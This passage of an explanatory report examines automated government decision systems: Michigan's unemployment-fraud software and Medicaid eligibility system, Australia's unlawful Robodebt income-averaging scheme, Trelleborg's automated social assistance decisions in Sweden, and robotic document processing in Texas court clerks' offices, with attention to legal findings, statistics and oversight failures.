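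The lawsuit against the vendors was less successful. FAST argued that it had only built what the state ordered, and CSG argued that it had no power over policy. The district court accepted that the agency had ultimate control but found enough evidence of both companies' involvement to let the claims proceed. It refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. In June 2023, the federal appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that Geskey and Moffett-Massey were immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs, because no clearly established law had prohibited the procedures used in the plaintiffs' cases. These plaintiffs had received notices and a right to appeal months or years before the agency took any money. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending then.

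### The money from penalties

The state was earning money from the fraud findings while claimants were contesting them. Michigan Public reported that penalties and interest in the agency's contingent fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. Kohl gives a figure of $69 million for a year after the launch. The fund also includes penalties from people who did commit fraud, so its growth does not measure how much the state took wrongly. Still, the agency had a financial reason not to question a rising number of fraud findings.

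In August 2017, the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Refunds understate the harm, because many people had paid little or nothing by the time of the review. In the May 2017 count, only 13% of reversals led to a refund. The debt itself could still have harmed claimants. Nancy DeRocco filed for bankruptcy after the agency began taking a quarter of her pay. The state later cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment. Kohl reports that in 2024 the agency was still collecting from some people who had missed the 30-day deadline, because it treats the findings against them as final.

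### Errors in Michigan's Medicaid system

The state has hired the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS, at a cost of about $78 million, according to Kohl. Deloitte already operates Bridges, the software Michigan uses to assess eligibility for food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. In July 2026, KFF Health News published *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*, an investigation into errors in that system.

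Marie Noon, who has a rare form of arthritis, applied in August 2025 to a programme for disabled adults who work. The state rejected her application the next month, saying she was not disabled and earned too much. Medicaid is supposed to count only half the earnings of some disabled applicants. Noon's lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, believes that Bridges did not register Noon's disability, although the state already had the information, and so used the wrong income formula. Noon paid for her medicines herself until the state approved her application in January 2026.

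Other disabled people lost their full coverage when the system enrolled them in Plan First, which pays only for family planning and sexual health care. A lobbyist for mental health providers complained to the state about this in September 2024. Since January 2025, the software has had to evaluate every other kind of coverage before approving Plan First, but the state says it did not make this change to correct system errors. The state and Deloitte deny that there is a systemic problem with disability cases.

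Enrolment in the Medicaid category that includes disabled people fell by 10% over about four years. The state attributes this partly to post-pandemic renewals and to people moving into other categories, so the decline does not show how often Bridges makes mistakes. Kolosova's organisation hears of two or three refusals a month from the programme Noon applied to. That number includes only people who suspected an error and knew whom to call.

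## Automated welfare debts in Australia: the Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients using a calculation that the law did not allow. The scheme, which the press named Robodebt, compared the earnings people had declared to Centrelink, the department's benefits service, with the annual earnings employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient did not explain why, software spread the annual earnings evenly over the year and calculated a debt. As with MiDAS in Michigan, the agency could treat a person's failure to reply as sufficient grounds for a debt. The government later refunded 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people.

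### What staff did before 2015

The department had matched its records against tax data for years, and found about 300,000 discrepancies annually. Staff reviewed only about 20,000 of these, choosing the largest discrepancies and the most likely overpayments. According to the overview of the Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation (reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). If there was none, the officer required the employer to supply more specific pay information. The department might raise a debt only after these checks.

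Robodebt removed these inquiries. The department now treated the employer's annual figure as enough to raise a debt, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it, and left the recipient to find evidence against it. Officers had sometimes averaged earnings before, often when the recipient agreed that the result matched their actual earnings. Under Robodebt, averaging became automatic whenever the recipient did not supply other information that the department accepted. The department also began to pursue debts from several past years at once, going back to 2010–11.

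Elea Wurth, a Deloitte partner who studied the system for the Royal Commission, found that it used "relatively basic" automation that involved no artificial intelligence and could not learn from its mistakes, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a 'red flag' for watchdog* (2023).

### How averaging creates a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the tax year on benefit with no earnings. She declares all this correctly. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. Dividing that by 26 gives $1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

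A simplified version of the income test shows the effect. In this version, the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200.

| Each fortnight on benefit | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $400 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $200 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $400 |

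Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to $5,200, although the woman owes nothing. The department could add a 10% penalty, for a total of $5,720.

Averaging gives the right answer only if someone earned the same amount in every fortnight of the period. Employers did not have to report a period more precise than the tax year. If her employer had given the dates of her job, the software could have averaged her wages over the correct 13 fortnights and found no debt, but correct dates would not have helped people with irregular shifts. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, writes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that the method works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A student who finishes a course in November and starts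 work in January receives months of benefits and months of full-time wages in the same tax year.

Recipients could correct the figures online, but many triggered the averaging by confirming them. The department's letter asked them to confirm their employer's name and their earnings for the period, and they did so because the total was right. Nobody warned them that the software would then divide that total evenly across the period. Others never saw the letter, because it went to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. Only about 40% of people had contacted the department in the 2015 pilots, so it could have expected most debts to be based on averages. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averages, 76% of those the department had put through the online system.

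The software itself sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. The department had planned to test the screens with users in 2017, after the launch.

### From 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week

In November 2016, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, announced that the online system was starting 20,000 compliance interventions a week, up from 20,000 a year. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the media release, which also gave a figure of $4.5 million in debts a day. The broadcaster SBS put the previous figure at $295,000 a day.

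This 52-fold rise counts cases started, whereas throughput usually counts cases completed. Interventions had also changed, from an officer investigating the case to a computer sending a letter. The old figure also covered only one kind of check. In 2013–14, the department made 869,082 compliance interventions of all kinds, including reminders to report income, and raised 101,331 debts from them, according to Arthur's analysis of the 2015 budget for the Australian Parliament. Still, Robodebt raised debts very quickly. SBS reported more than 133,000 in the second half of 2016.

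The budget proposal depended on a large number of reviews. The government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly from matching income data. The department planned 866,857 reviews for three past tax years and gross savings of $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 per review. The Royal Commission faulted this reasoning because a discrepancy does not always mean an overpayment, and because staff had already reviewed the 20,000 or so files they considered most promising for each of those years. Those files had probably yielded most of the money.

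The savings also depended on using few staff. The department expected most cases to run entirely online and aimed to reduce, or preferably eliminate, human involvement on its side. The Royal Commission's overview does not give this as a number of posts, so it is not possible to calculate cases per staff member. According to Arthur, the department received $204.9 million over five years for its wider compliance programme and expected to carry out 900,000 additional investigations and interventions over four years, which suggests a planned cost of roughly $230 each.

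The online system worked so poorly that the department needed more people than it had planned for and had to bring in large numbers of short-term and agency workers to deal with enquiries.

### Work passed to recipients, phone lines and tribunals

The job of collecting evidence moved from officers, who could legally require employers to supply pay records, to recipients, who could only ask for them. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefit. The department was asking about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

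The department left its compliance division's phone number out of the letters to make people respond online. It told compliance officers to direct anyone who got through back to the website. *Centrelink debt system a 'success'* (The New Daily, January 2017) reported that more than 42 million calls to Centrelink had met an engaged signal since July 2016, and that leaked documents advised frontline staff not to help clients process disputes. The 42 million includes repeated attempts and calls about other matters, so it does not measure the work Robodebt caused, but people disputing a debt were competing for the same lines.

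People who persisted could take their case to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then had to do the checks that compliance officers had once done. But they first had to suspect that the debt was miscalculated, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

### Why the debts were unlawful

The Social Security Act 1991 bases entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight. Averaging annual income can't establish those fortnightly amounts without evidence that the person's earnings were steady. In November 2019, in a case brought by a recipient named Amato, the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The fault was in the averaging rule, so a clerk who applied it by hand would also have broken the law. Staff handled the cases in the 2015 pilot and the manual programme that preceded the online system, but the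 department still relied on the annual figure when someone failed to respond.

The Royal Commission identified two further legal problems. The letters told recipients that they "need to" provide information, but the department had not invoked any of its statutory powers to require it. The 10% penalty presupposed that a person had failed to report a change in income, which an average could not prove either.

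Parliament could in principle have authorised averaging, but only by retrospectively changing the basis on which people had received benefits years before. The Royal Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition.

### How the scheme survived legal advice and tribunal rulings

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need legislation. He agreed that they should develop both the plan and the necessary legal changes. Within two weeks, they had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required. A Cabinet committee approved it in March.

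The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, began to examine the scheme when complaints multiplied in early 2017. The Department of Social Services obtained a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, who wrote that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The department gave the Ombudsman this opinion. When he pressed, it also gave him the 2014 advice and falsely claimed that the proposal had changed in between. In his April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised technical faults but concluded that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal. The Department of Human Services also hired the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to improve the scheme, but never took delivery of the firm's critical report.

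Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level and obtained a clear answer. Instead, it corrected the individual cases as directed and continued to average other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them. A tribunal ruling can correct a general rule only if the agency applies it to other cases.

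In August 2018, a law firm advised in draft that income averaging was not a permissible way to calculate debts. The department that had commissioned the advice neither had it finalised nor acted on it. When a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, officials recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. The government conceded the Amato case and stopped raising debts based solely on averaging only after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, had also rejected the method in September 2019.

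### The defences of ministers and officials

In early 2017, ministers defended the scheme by pointing to its results. Christian Porter, then the social services minister, said that it was "working exceptionally well" and had recovered $300 million in six months. According to SBS, the government had collected only $24 million of that sum. The $300 million was the total the department claimed people owed, so more false debts would have made the scheme look more successful.

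Tudge presented the scheme as a matter of fairness to taxpayers, who expected integrity in the welfare system. He acknowledged to SBS that people could explain the discrepancy in 20% of cases. This figure does not measure how often the system was wrong, because it leaves out people who never received the letter, could not find their payslips, or confirmed an annual total without knowing how the department would use it.

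When recipients did not respond, the department could still require pay records from employers, as it had done before 2015, so averaging was not the last resort. This weakens officials' more substantial argument, that averaging used the best evidence available in such cases, though an agency does need some way to proceed when people ignore its letters.

After the Royal Commission reported, senior figures from the former government maintained they had stopped the programme once they learned of its problems. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), written when their political opponents were in government, calls this demonstrably false. It cites 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the scheme's next two versions. About four in five reviews therefore came after newspapers had widely reported the errors.

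The judge who approved the first class-action settlement in 2021 was inclined to blame Robodebt on incompetence. Civil Service World's *Rage against the machine* reports his remark that, given the choice, one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy. He did not yet have the documents that the Royal Commission later obtained.

### Refunds and compensation

In May 2020, the government announced that it would refund what people had paid on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and cancel whatever they still owed. The cancelled debts totalled $1.751 billion. People had also brought a class action, which the government settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start.

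Refunds and cancelled debts make up most of the settlement's value, which is often put at $1.2 billion or more. The additional compensation was $112 million for about 400,000 people, an average of $280 each. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, more than half of them received less than $300, and a quarter received less than $50.

After the Royal Commission's findings, the claimants' lawyers sought more compensation in a second case, known as Knox. In September 2025, the government agreed to settle it for a further $475 million, over four times the original compensation. In September 2026, Parliament passed a bill that exempts the Knox payments from certain rules (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

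The scheme lost money even without the second settlement. The Royal Commission estimated that the government had spent $971.4 million on running and unwinding it, for a net cost of $565.2 million, according to the minister Bill Shorten in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The scheme therefore saved only $406 million. The government had eventually expected it to save $4.7 billion, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*.

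### The Royal Commission and Operation Myrtleford

In July 2023, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and found that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The manual programme suggests that automation played a more limited role in the harm. Staff applying the averaging rule by hand would also have raised false debts, though far fewer, and an officer who phoned the recipient or the employer could have discovered the mistake.

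The Royal Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter of its report. In April 2024 the NACC decided to take no action. After complaints, the NACC's inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and an independent reviewer then recommended an investigation. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) sets out the results. Investigators heard from the six and 33 other witnesses in private.

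The commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of the Department of Human Services had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015 as they prepared the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson of the Department of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services.

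These findings are narrower than the Royal Commission's because the anti-corruption commission examined particular events against a statutory definition of corruption and did not reassess the whole scheme. Clearing someone of corruption therefore did not mean approving of how they had handled the scheme. The commission referred neither Withnell nor Wilson for prosecution. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt and could not have admitted key statements the two had made to the investigation. NBR's *New report puts 'Robodebt' scandal to bed, but smell lingers* argues that the lack of action raises questions about the commission's effectiveness. Nearly seven years after the government abandoned averaging, the consequences for individuals have been far smaller than the cost to the state.

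### The promised law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It said that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review, agencies should explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body with the power to audit such systems.

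In November 2023, the government committed to a framework of this kind. It consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026, it again listed the framework among its plans for AI, this time as something to develop. Other reforms moved faster. A year after the government's response, Shorten reported in *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage* that Services Australia, the renamed Department of Human Services, had carried out 25 of the 26 recommendations assigned to it. The unfinished one concerned the governance of data-matching with the tax office, the practice that Robodebt grew out of.

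OPC, the office that drafts federal bills, already tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make administrative decisions under legislation. From 10 December 2026, organisations must also disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions their computer programs make using personal information, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

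Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to assess risks before automating and to explain automated decisions to the people affected. Staff would have to be able to override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register of systems and let the Ombudsman audit them. Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore?* (2026) reports that parliament had passed changes to the national disability insurance scheme in late August amid fears of a second Robodebt, which the government denied.

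A public register and published rules might have exposed averaging much sooner, since lawyers outside the government would have recognised the problem. An audit alone might not have done so. The Ombudsman examined Robodebt's rules in 2017 and accepted them, after officials had misled him about the legal advice. More broadly, Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose article on averaging had helped to prompt the 2018 legal advice, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

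## Automated social assistance decisions in Trelleborg, Sweden

Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people in southern Sweden, was the country's first municipality to let software decide applications for social assistance. This is last-resort support for people whose other income doesn't cover their basic needs, and recipients must do what they can to support themselves. From 2017, the software decided about three in ten applications without a caseworker. Unlike MiDAS and Robodebt, it mostly pays money out. Other municipalities wanted to copy the model, although most of the evidence for its success came from Trelleborg itself.

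### From application to decision

A first-time applicant meets a caseworker in person and then has to reapply every month. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare*, the software handles reapplications filed online. The applicant logs in with an electronic ID and enters the household members, their income, and expenses such as rent, medicine and childcare.

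According to Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen's *Digital Discretion* (2022), the robotic process automation software then copies the form into the case management system and transfers the data to a spreadsheet to compare them with other agencies' records. Those records come from a database that combines information from seven agencies, including tax and income statements and student loans. The software also compares the entries with last month's and checks that the applicant has a current activity plan, which sets out the steps towards finding a job. If the applicant's circumstances have changed significantly, the software stops and forwards the application to a caseworker.

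The applicant gets a text message and an email when there is a decision. She can read it in her online account, along with instructions for appealing. Staff at the town hall's help desk will explain a refusal but won't write the appeal for her. Caseworkers review the appeals.

Applicants normally don't have to prove what they enter. A manager told the researchers that staff ask about one in ten applicants for documents. In May 2019 the municipality began requiring some documents, such as a rental contract or rent invoice, with new applications. These checks can catch false information, but they don't test whether the software applied the rules correctly.

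The municipality filmed a caseworker at work and programmed the software to follow the same steps. Lupita Svensson, a social work researcher at Lund University, warned that this approach can copy the norms and values of existing practice into a system that officials then call impartial.

In 2017, caseworkers still handled all refusals by hand. By October 2018, the software could produce some of them, but a manager said refusals were much harder to program than approvals because there are so many possible reasons for them. Leaving the difficult refusals to caseworkers limited the harm the software could do by itself, although it could still pay somebody too little.

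### The share decided by software

The earliest figures in Ranerup and Henriksen's *Value positions viewed through the lens of automated decision-making* are from August 2017, when the software handled about 70% of applications with help from caseworkers and decided 41% of these itself, or about 29% of the total. According to later municipal reports, it handled 30% of online applications entirely and 85% at least partly. At a conference, Schlyter (2018), the manager in charge of the process, presented monthly figures showing that the software calculated the benefit in 63–79% of cases but made the decision and the payment in only 26–37%. AlgorithmWatch gives a figure of about one in three reapplications in early 2020.

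These figures all come, or seem to come, from the municipality, but they agree well. They show that the share hardly grew in three years, although the municipality was aiming for 85% of online applications.

Officials were reluctant to say that the software made decisions. One manager argued that the meeting between applicant and caseworker was an important part of the decision, and a caseworker said staff told applicants their forms were "read automatically". But the meeting is mainly about finding work, and if nobody looks at the applicant's income and rent for that month before the software approves the payment, the decision is automated.

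### Faster decisions before the software

Trelleborg's best-known result is faster decisions. Annergård and Mårtensson (2018), in *Automatiserad ärendehantering*, a report for the Swedish association of local authorities, repeat the municipality's own figures: decisions took an average of eight days before the change, and those on online applications took at most 24 hours after it.

Most of this improvement came before Trelleborg introduced robotic process automation. The municipality began taking online applications in September 2015, and Ranerup and Henriksen, citing a municipal report, write that 97% of applicants that year received a decision within one day. The automation followed more than a year later, after the municipality had simplified the form, stopped asking most people for receipts and begun to offer meetings the day after an application. The software takes between 3 and 17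 minutes per case, but the earlier reduction from eight days to one matters far more to someone waiting for rent money.

### Eleven caseworkers or thirty hours

The number of caseworkers the software replaced is much less clear. The Eticas Foundation, citing a 2019 publication by AlgorithmWatch, writes that Trelleborg cut its caseworkers from 11 to 3. Other accounts of the model do not confirm these numbers. Annergård and Mårtensson report only that the municipality moved about 30 hours of casework a week to cases that require individual judgement. That is roughly one full-time post, compared with the reduction of eight caseworkers that Eticas reports. Against this saving, the municipality planned to spend 600,000 kronor on improving the software in 2018 alone.

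The software's vendor, UiPath, says the town received over 300 applications a month. At that volume, saving 30 hours a week means saving about 26 minutes per application, which is plausible for work that consists largely of copying data between systems. Eleven full-time caseworkers would have had about five hours for each application, so if the figure is right, they must have done much more than decide applications. A cut to three would have raised the number of applications per caseworker from about 27 to 100 a month, but this doesn't count the labour-market caseworkers who now meet the applicants.

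Trelleborg had moved social assistance from its social services to its Labour Market Agency, and this probably explains more of the change than the software does. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen found that many caseworkers could now concentrate on helping people find work. Others dealt with appeals and complicated refusals or helped to develop the software. The interviews suggest that caseworkers lost tasks and changed roles but kept their jobs, though the researchers did not count posts. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, which automated about half of its parental benefit applications, did report such figures, with 595 full-time posts for that benefit in 2013 and 435 in 2017.

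### Why payments fell

Schlyter also reported in her presentation that 450 people left social assistance for work or study in 2017, up from 369 in 2016, while payments fell from 39.2 million kronor to 34.9 million. She told AlgorithmWatch that the software and the relocation of staff had led to lower payments.

The software can't find anyone a job, so it could only have affected payments through what staff did with the time it saved. That time equalled one post, which is little to explain a 22% rise in departures. The municipality was also making many other changes. Caseworkers met applicants soon after they applied, drew up activity plans, coached them for interviews and contacted employers, and recipients had to attend job-search sessions. Schlyter's slides contrast a "social perspective" with a "labour market perspective" that puts the workplace first, and list automation as only one part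 of the model. A better local job market, or stricter demands that discouraged people from applying, would also have reduced payments.

Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen say they did not measure how much of the saving came from administration and how much from people supporting themselves. They interviewed politicians, managers and caseworkers but no applicants, and did not examine whether the decisions were fair or uniform. Svensson (2019), in *Tekniken är den enkla biten*, a report produced with the social workers' union Akademikerförbundet SSR, found no studies of the effects of such automation in Sweden or elsewhere.

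The model was spreading long before such a study was possible. Vinnova, the state innovation agency, gave 1,245,000 kronor to a project to introduce it in other municipalities, according to the agency's *Implementation of the Trelleborg model*. The project began in December 2016, just before the software came into use.

### The resignations in Kungsbacka

Kungsbacka, some 300 kilometres north of Trelleborg, introduced the model in 2018. AlgorithmWatch reports that 12 of the town's 16 social workers left in protest and most never returned. The town still had no fully automated decisions in early 2020, so the social workers were protesting against a reorganisation and a plan to automate, not against mistakes by the software.

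Inger Grahn, a local union representative, said they doubted whether automated decisions were legal and opposed moving social assistance from the social services to the department of work. They feared that staff focused on getting adults into jobs would miss other problems in a family, especially those affecting children. Grahn said she knew of no algorithm that could take individual circumstances into account as the law requires.

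Trelleborg argued for the model on the grounds that software would take routine work off social workers. Schlyter told AlgorithmWatch that the main aim was to let staff spend their time meeting recipients instead of handling documents. She said every case still received an individual assessment, because a caseworker met each new applicant and a person looked at any new circumstances.

This is a fair answer to the complaint that software was taking over social work, provided that staff do spend the time on meetings, but a weaker answer to the worry about children. The software treats a month as routine if a family's rent and income stay the same. The form would not show that a child had stopped going to school, so a caseworker reading it would miss this too. Noticing such problems depends on someone trained to look for them continuing to meet the family, and the reorganisation gave those meetings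 to specialists in finding work.

The way Kungsbacka introduced the model also led to a complaint to IVO, the Swedish inspectorate for health and social care. According to the complaint, the town had told recipients that once the online system started, it would reject any application they had not filled in entirely correctly. Taken literally, this meant that a family could lose its basic support for the month because of a typing error. The responsible committee replied in November 2018 that its working model and guidelines complied with the law.

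### The dispute over the source code

In June 2018, Simon Vinge, chief economist of Akademikerförbundet SSR, asked Trelleborg how its software made decisions. Dissatisfied with the answers, he complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman in September 2019. He then received some screenshots and a flow chart, but said he still did not know what would lead to a refusal. Trelleborg maintained that it had supplied everything people had asked for.

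That autumn, the journalist Freddi Ramel requested the source code under Sweden's freedom of information law. The municipality refused, saying that the code was not an official document, and argued in court that it was a trade secret. The administrative court ruled against the municipality.

Ramel received 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files. Some of the files seemed to contain rules no longer in use, and the code depended on other programs and on data that Trelleborg had not released. Even with the code, an outsider could only slowly piece together a rough decision tree. Vinge said that having the code changed nothing. Applicants would have learned more from a page in plain Swedish listing the conditions for approval.

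The files also contained the names and personal identity numbers of about 250 people, apparently residents who had contacted or been contacted by the municipality about welfare. The data seem to have been there, visible to subcontractors, since 2017. The municipality released them to Ramel with the code. When AlgorithmWatch published its account, Trelleborg was still investigating how this had happened.

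### From a doubtful legal basis to a new law

Under the Local Government Act, a municipal committee could delegate decisions to an employee. Trelleborg and its lawyers believed that it could also delegate them to software, but AlgorithmWatch reports that no one else shared this view. A new Administrative Procedure Act had expressly allowed state agencies to automate decisions since 2018. A state agency could therefore pay parental benefit automatically, but a municipality had no clear right to automate social assistance decisions.

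In February 2020, the government ordered an inquiry into municipal decision-making, and its report, *En väl fungerande ordning för val och beslutsfattande i kommuner och regioner* (2021), led to a change in the law. The government's bill, *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner* (2022), proposed letting municipalities and regions delegate decisions to an "automated decision function" if the Administrative Procedure Act applied in full to the case and no other law prohibited it. The amending act, *SFS 2022:638* (2022), took effect on 1 July 2022. It does not allow this delegation for procurement, cases about systems in which users choose their own service provider, or decisions that cannot be appealed.

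Municipalities therefore now have the express authority that Trelleborg lacked when it started, but the change came more than five years after Trelleborg's first automated decisions and did not settle whether those decisions had been valid. The change also left doubts about safeguards. In *Remiss*, a Lund University response to the inquiry's proposal, Persson, Wenander and Carlin noted that scholars had questioned whether Swedish law gives people the protection that EU data protection rules require for automated decisions. They suggested considering further rules, particularly to make the procedure transparent. Vinge's long correspondence with Trelleborg suggests that such rules would have been useful.

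Automation has spread more slowly than municipalities expected. *Robothandläggare i socialtjänsten* (Arnelid, 2021) reports that by the end of 2019, 17 of Sweden's 290 municipalities had automated some of their work on social assistance and more than 100 planned to. More recent surveys cited in *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* found that around 10% of municipalities, or about 29, used robotic process automation. These include some where the software only prepares cases and a caseworker makes every decision.

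## Automated filing in American court clerks' offices

American courts enter every document they accept on the docket, the official record of what has happened in a case. Software now does part of this work in many clerks' offices. When it accepts or returns a document that no clerk has looked at, that is an automated decision, though not one about who wins the case. Judges later rely on the record it creates. Tarrant, Palm Beach, Fulton and Dallas counties use software sold by Tyler Technologies, which is also the source of most of the figures on how well it works there.

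### From upload to docket

Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for unpaid rent, and the tenant's lawyer files an answer. She uploads a PDF, picks the document type from a list, and types in the case number. Her upload reaches the court as an "envelope", which can hold several filings. A clerk opens it, reads enough to identify the document, and compares it with what the lawyer entered. If something is wrong, the clerk can return the filing for correction. Otherwise the clerk accepts it and enters it in the court's case management system.

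One filing can require several entries. The Collier County Clerk in Florida says that when a defence lawyer files a notice that she is representing someone, a clerk would normally docket the notice, add her to the case, enter a plea of not guilty, possibly change a court date and send her the charging document.

Tyler Technologies' *Robotic Processing Automation (RPA) in Tarrant County* (2024), a presentation to Texas court officials, describes five programs, which it calls robots, that share this work. The first monitors the queue and locks each new filing for automated review. The second downloads and classifies the document, and the third compares its contents with what the filer entered. The fourth corrects the entries in the e-filing system and accepts, returns or rejects the envelope. The fifth updates the clerk's own case management system. AI reads the documents, and robotic process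 automation handles most of the other steps.

### The confidence threshold

A program that classifies documents can give each possible document type a confidence score, such as 0.97 that the tenant's document is an answer and 0.02 that it is a motion. The office sets a threshold, say 0.95. The software processes filings that score above it and sends the others to a clerk. The program can also score its reading of details such as the case number, so one smudged digit may send a filing to a clerk.

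Smart Cities Connect reports that in Charlotte County, Florida, staff decide what to do with doubtful filings, and the system learns from their corrections. The Maricopa County Clerk of the Superior Court's *AI Initiative* describes a check in Arizona in which two programs read the same document and compare their confidence levels to determine whether a person should review it.

A higher threshold reduces errors but gives clerks more filings to read. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 filings, a threshold of 0.90 might let 800 through, 24 of them wrong. Raising it to 0.98 might let only 500 through, 5 of them wrong, but clerks would have to read 500 filings instead of 200. The score is only the program's estimate, and an unfamiliar form can score highly and still be misclassified. An office therefore needs people to check a sample to find out whether filings that score 0.97 are right 97% of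 the time.

### The top producer in Tarrant County

Tarrant County, which includes Fort Worth, uses the software in three of its county courts at law and in its two probate courts. The table combines figures for overlapping periods from the 2024 presentation and an earlier one, Tyler Technologies' *Tyler's CSI Solution Demo* (2023).

| Tarrant County courts and period | All filings | Worked by the robot | Returned |
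|---|---|---|---|
| County courts at law, January to 7 November 2023 | 75,153 | 12,240 | 7 |
| County courts at law, April 2023 to April 2024 | 93,593 | 18,358 | 220 |
| Probate courts, January to 7 November 2023 | 68,186 | 8,663 | 3 |
| Probate courts, April 2023 to April 2024 | 78,064 | 12,755 | 228 |

In the year to April 2024, the robot handled just under 20% of the filings in the county courts at law, more than any of the office's 25 other "resources", Tyler's term for whoever works the queue, including the robot. The others averaged about 3,000 filings each, a sixth of the robot's total.

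Tyler Technologies puts the average time a Texas clerk needs to review an envelope at 2.15 minutes. At that speed, the robot's 13,147 envelopes would take a clerk about 470 hours, which is less than a third of a full-time post at 1,600 hours a year and far less than the output of six clerks. All 63,262 envelopes that these courts received would take about 2,270 hours, or 1.4 posts, so the other 25 resources must have spent most of their time on other work.

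That leaves out the time spent entering the filings in the case management system. In an early test in Okaloosa County, Florida, this took a person seven minutes and the software two, according to the Court Technology Bulletin blog. If the robot saved seven minutes on each of its 18,358 filings, that would add about 2,140 hours. On these rough assumptions, the robot did the work of about one and a half posts, before subtracting the time staff spent training and checking it.

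The Texas Judicial Council's *Data Committee Report & Recommendations* (2024) says the software cut intake time from days to minutes. This can't be true of all filings, since people still handled four out of five.

### Why few returns do not mean few errors

Tyler presents the robot's low return rate, 1.19% in the county courts at law, as a good result. But a return usually means that the software found a fault in the filing. The software can make errors by accepting a defective filing, returning a sound one, or docketing a filing incorrectly. The return rate includes only the second kind of error and does not separate it from correct returns. Because the rate omits defective filings that were accepted, it would be zero if the robot accepted everything.

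The return rate also changed too abruptly to be a measure of accuracy. The robot had returned only 7 filings in these courts by 7 November 2023, so at least 213 of the 220 returns came in the next five months or so. A change in the robot's settings is a more likely explanation than lawyers becoming so much more careless over one winter. The 2023 presentation lists only accepting and returning among the robot's actions, and the 2024 presentation adds rejecting.

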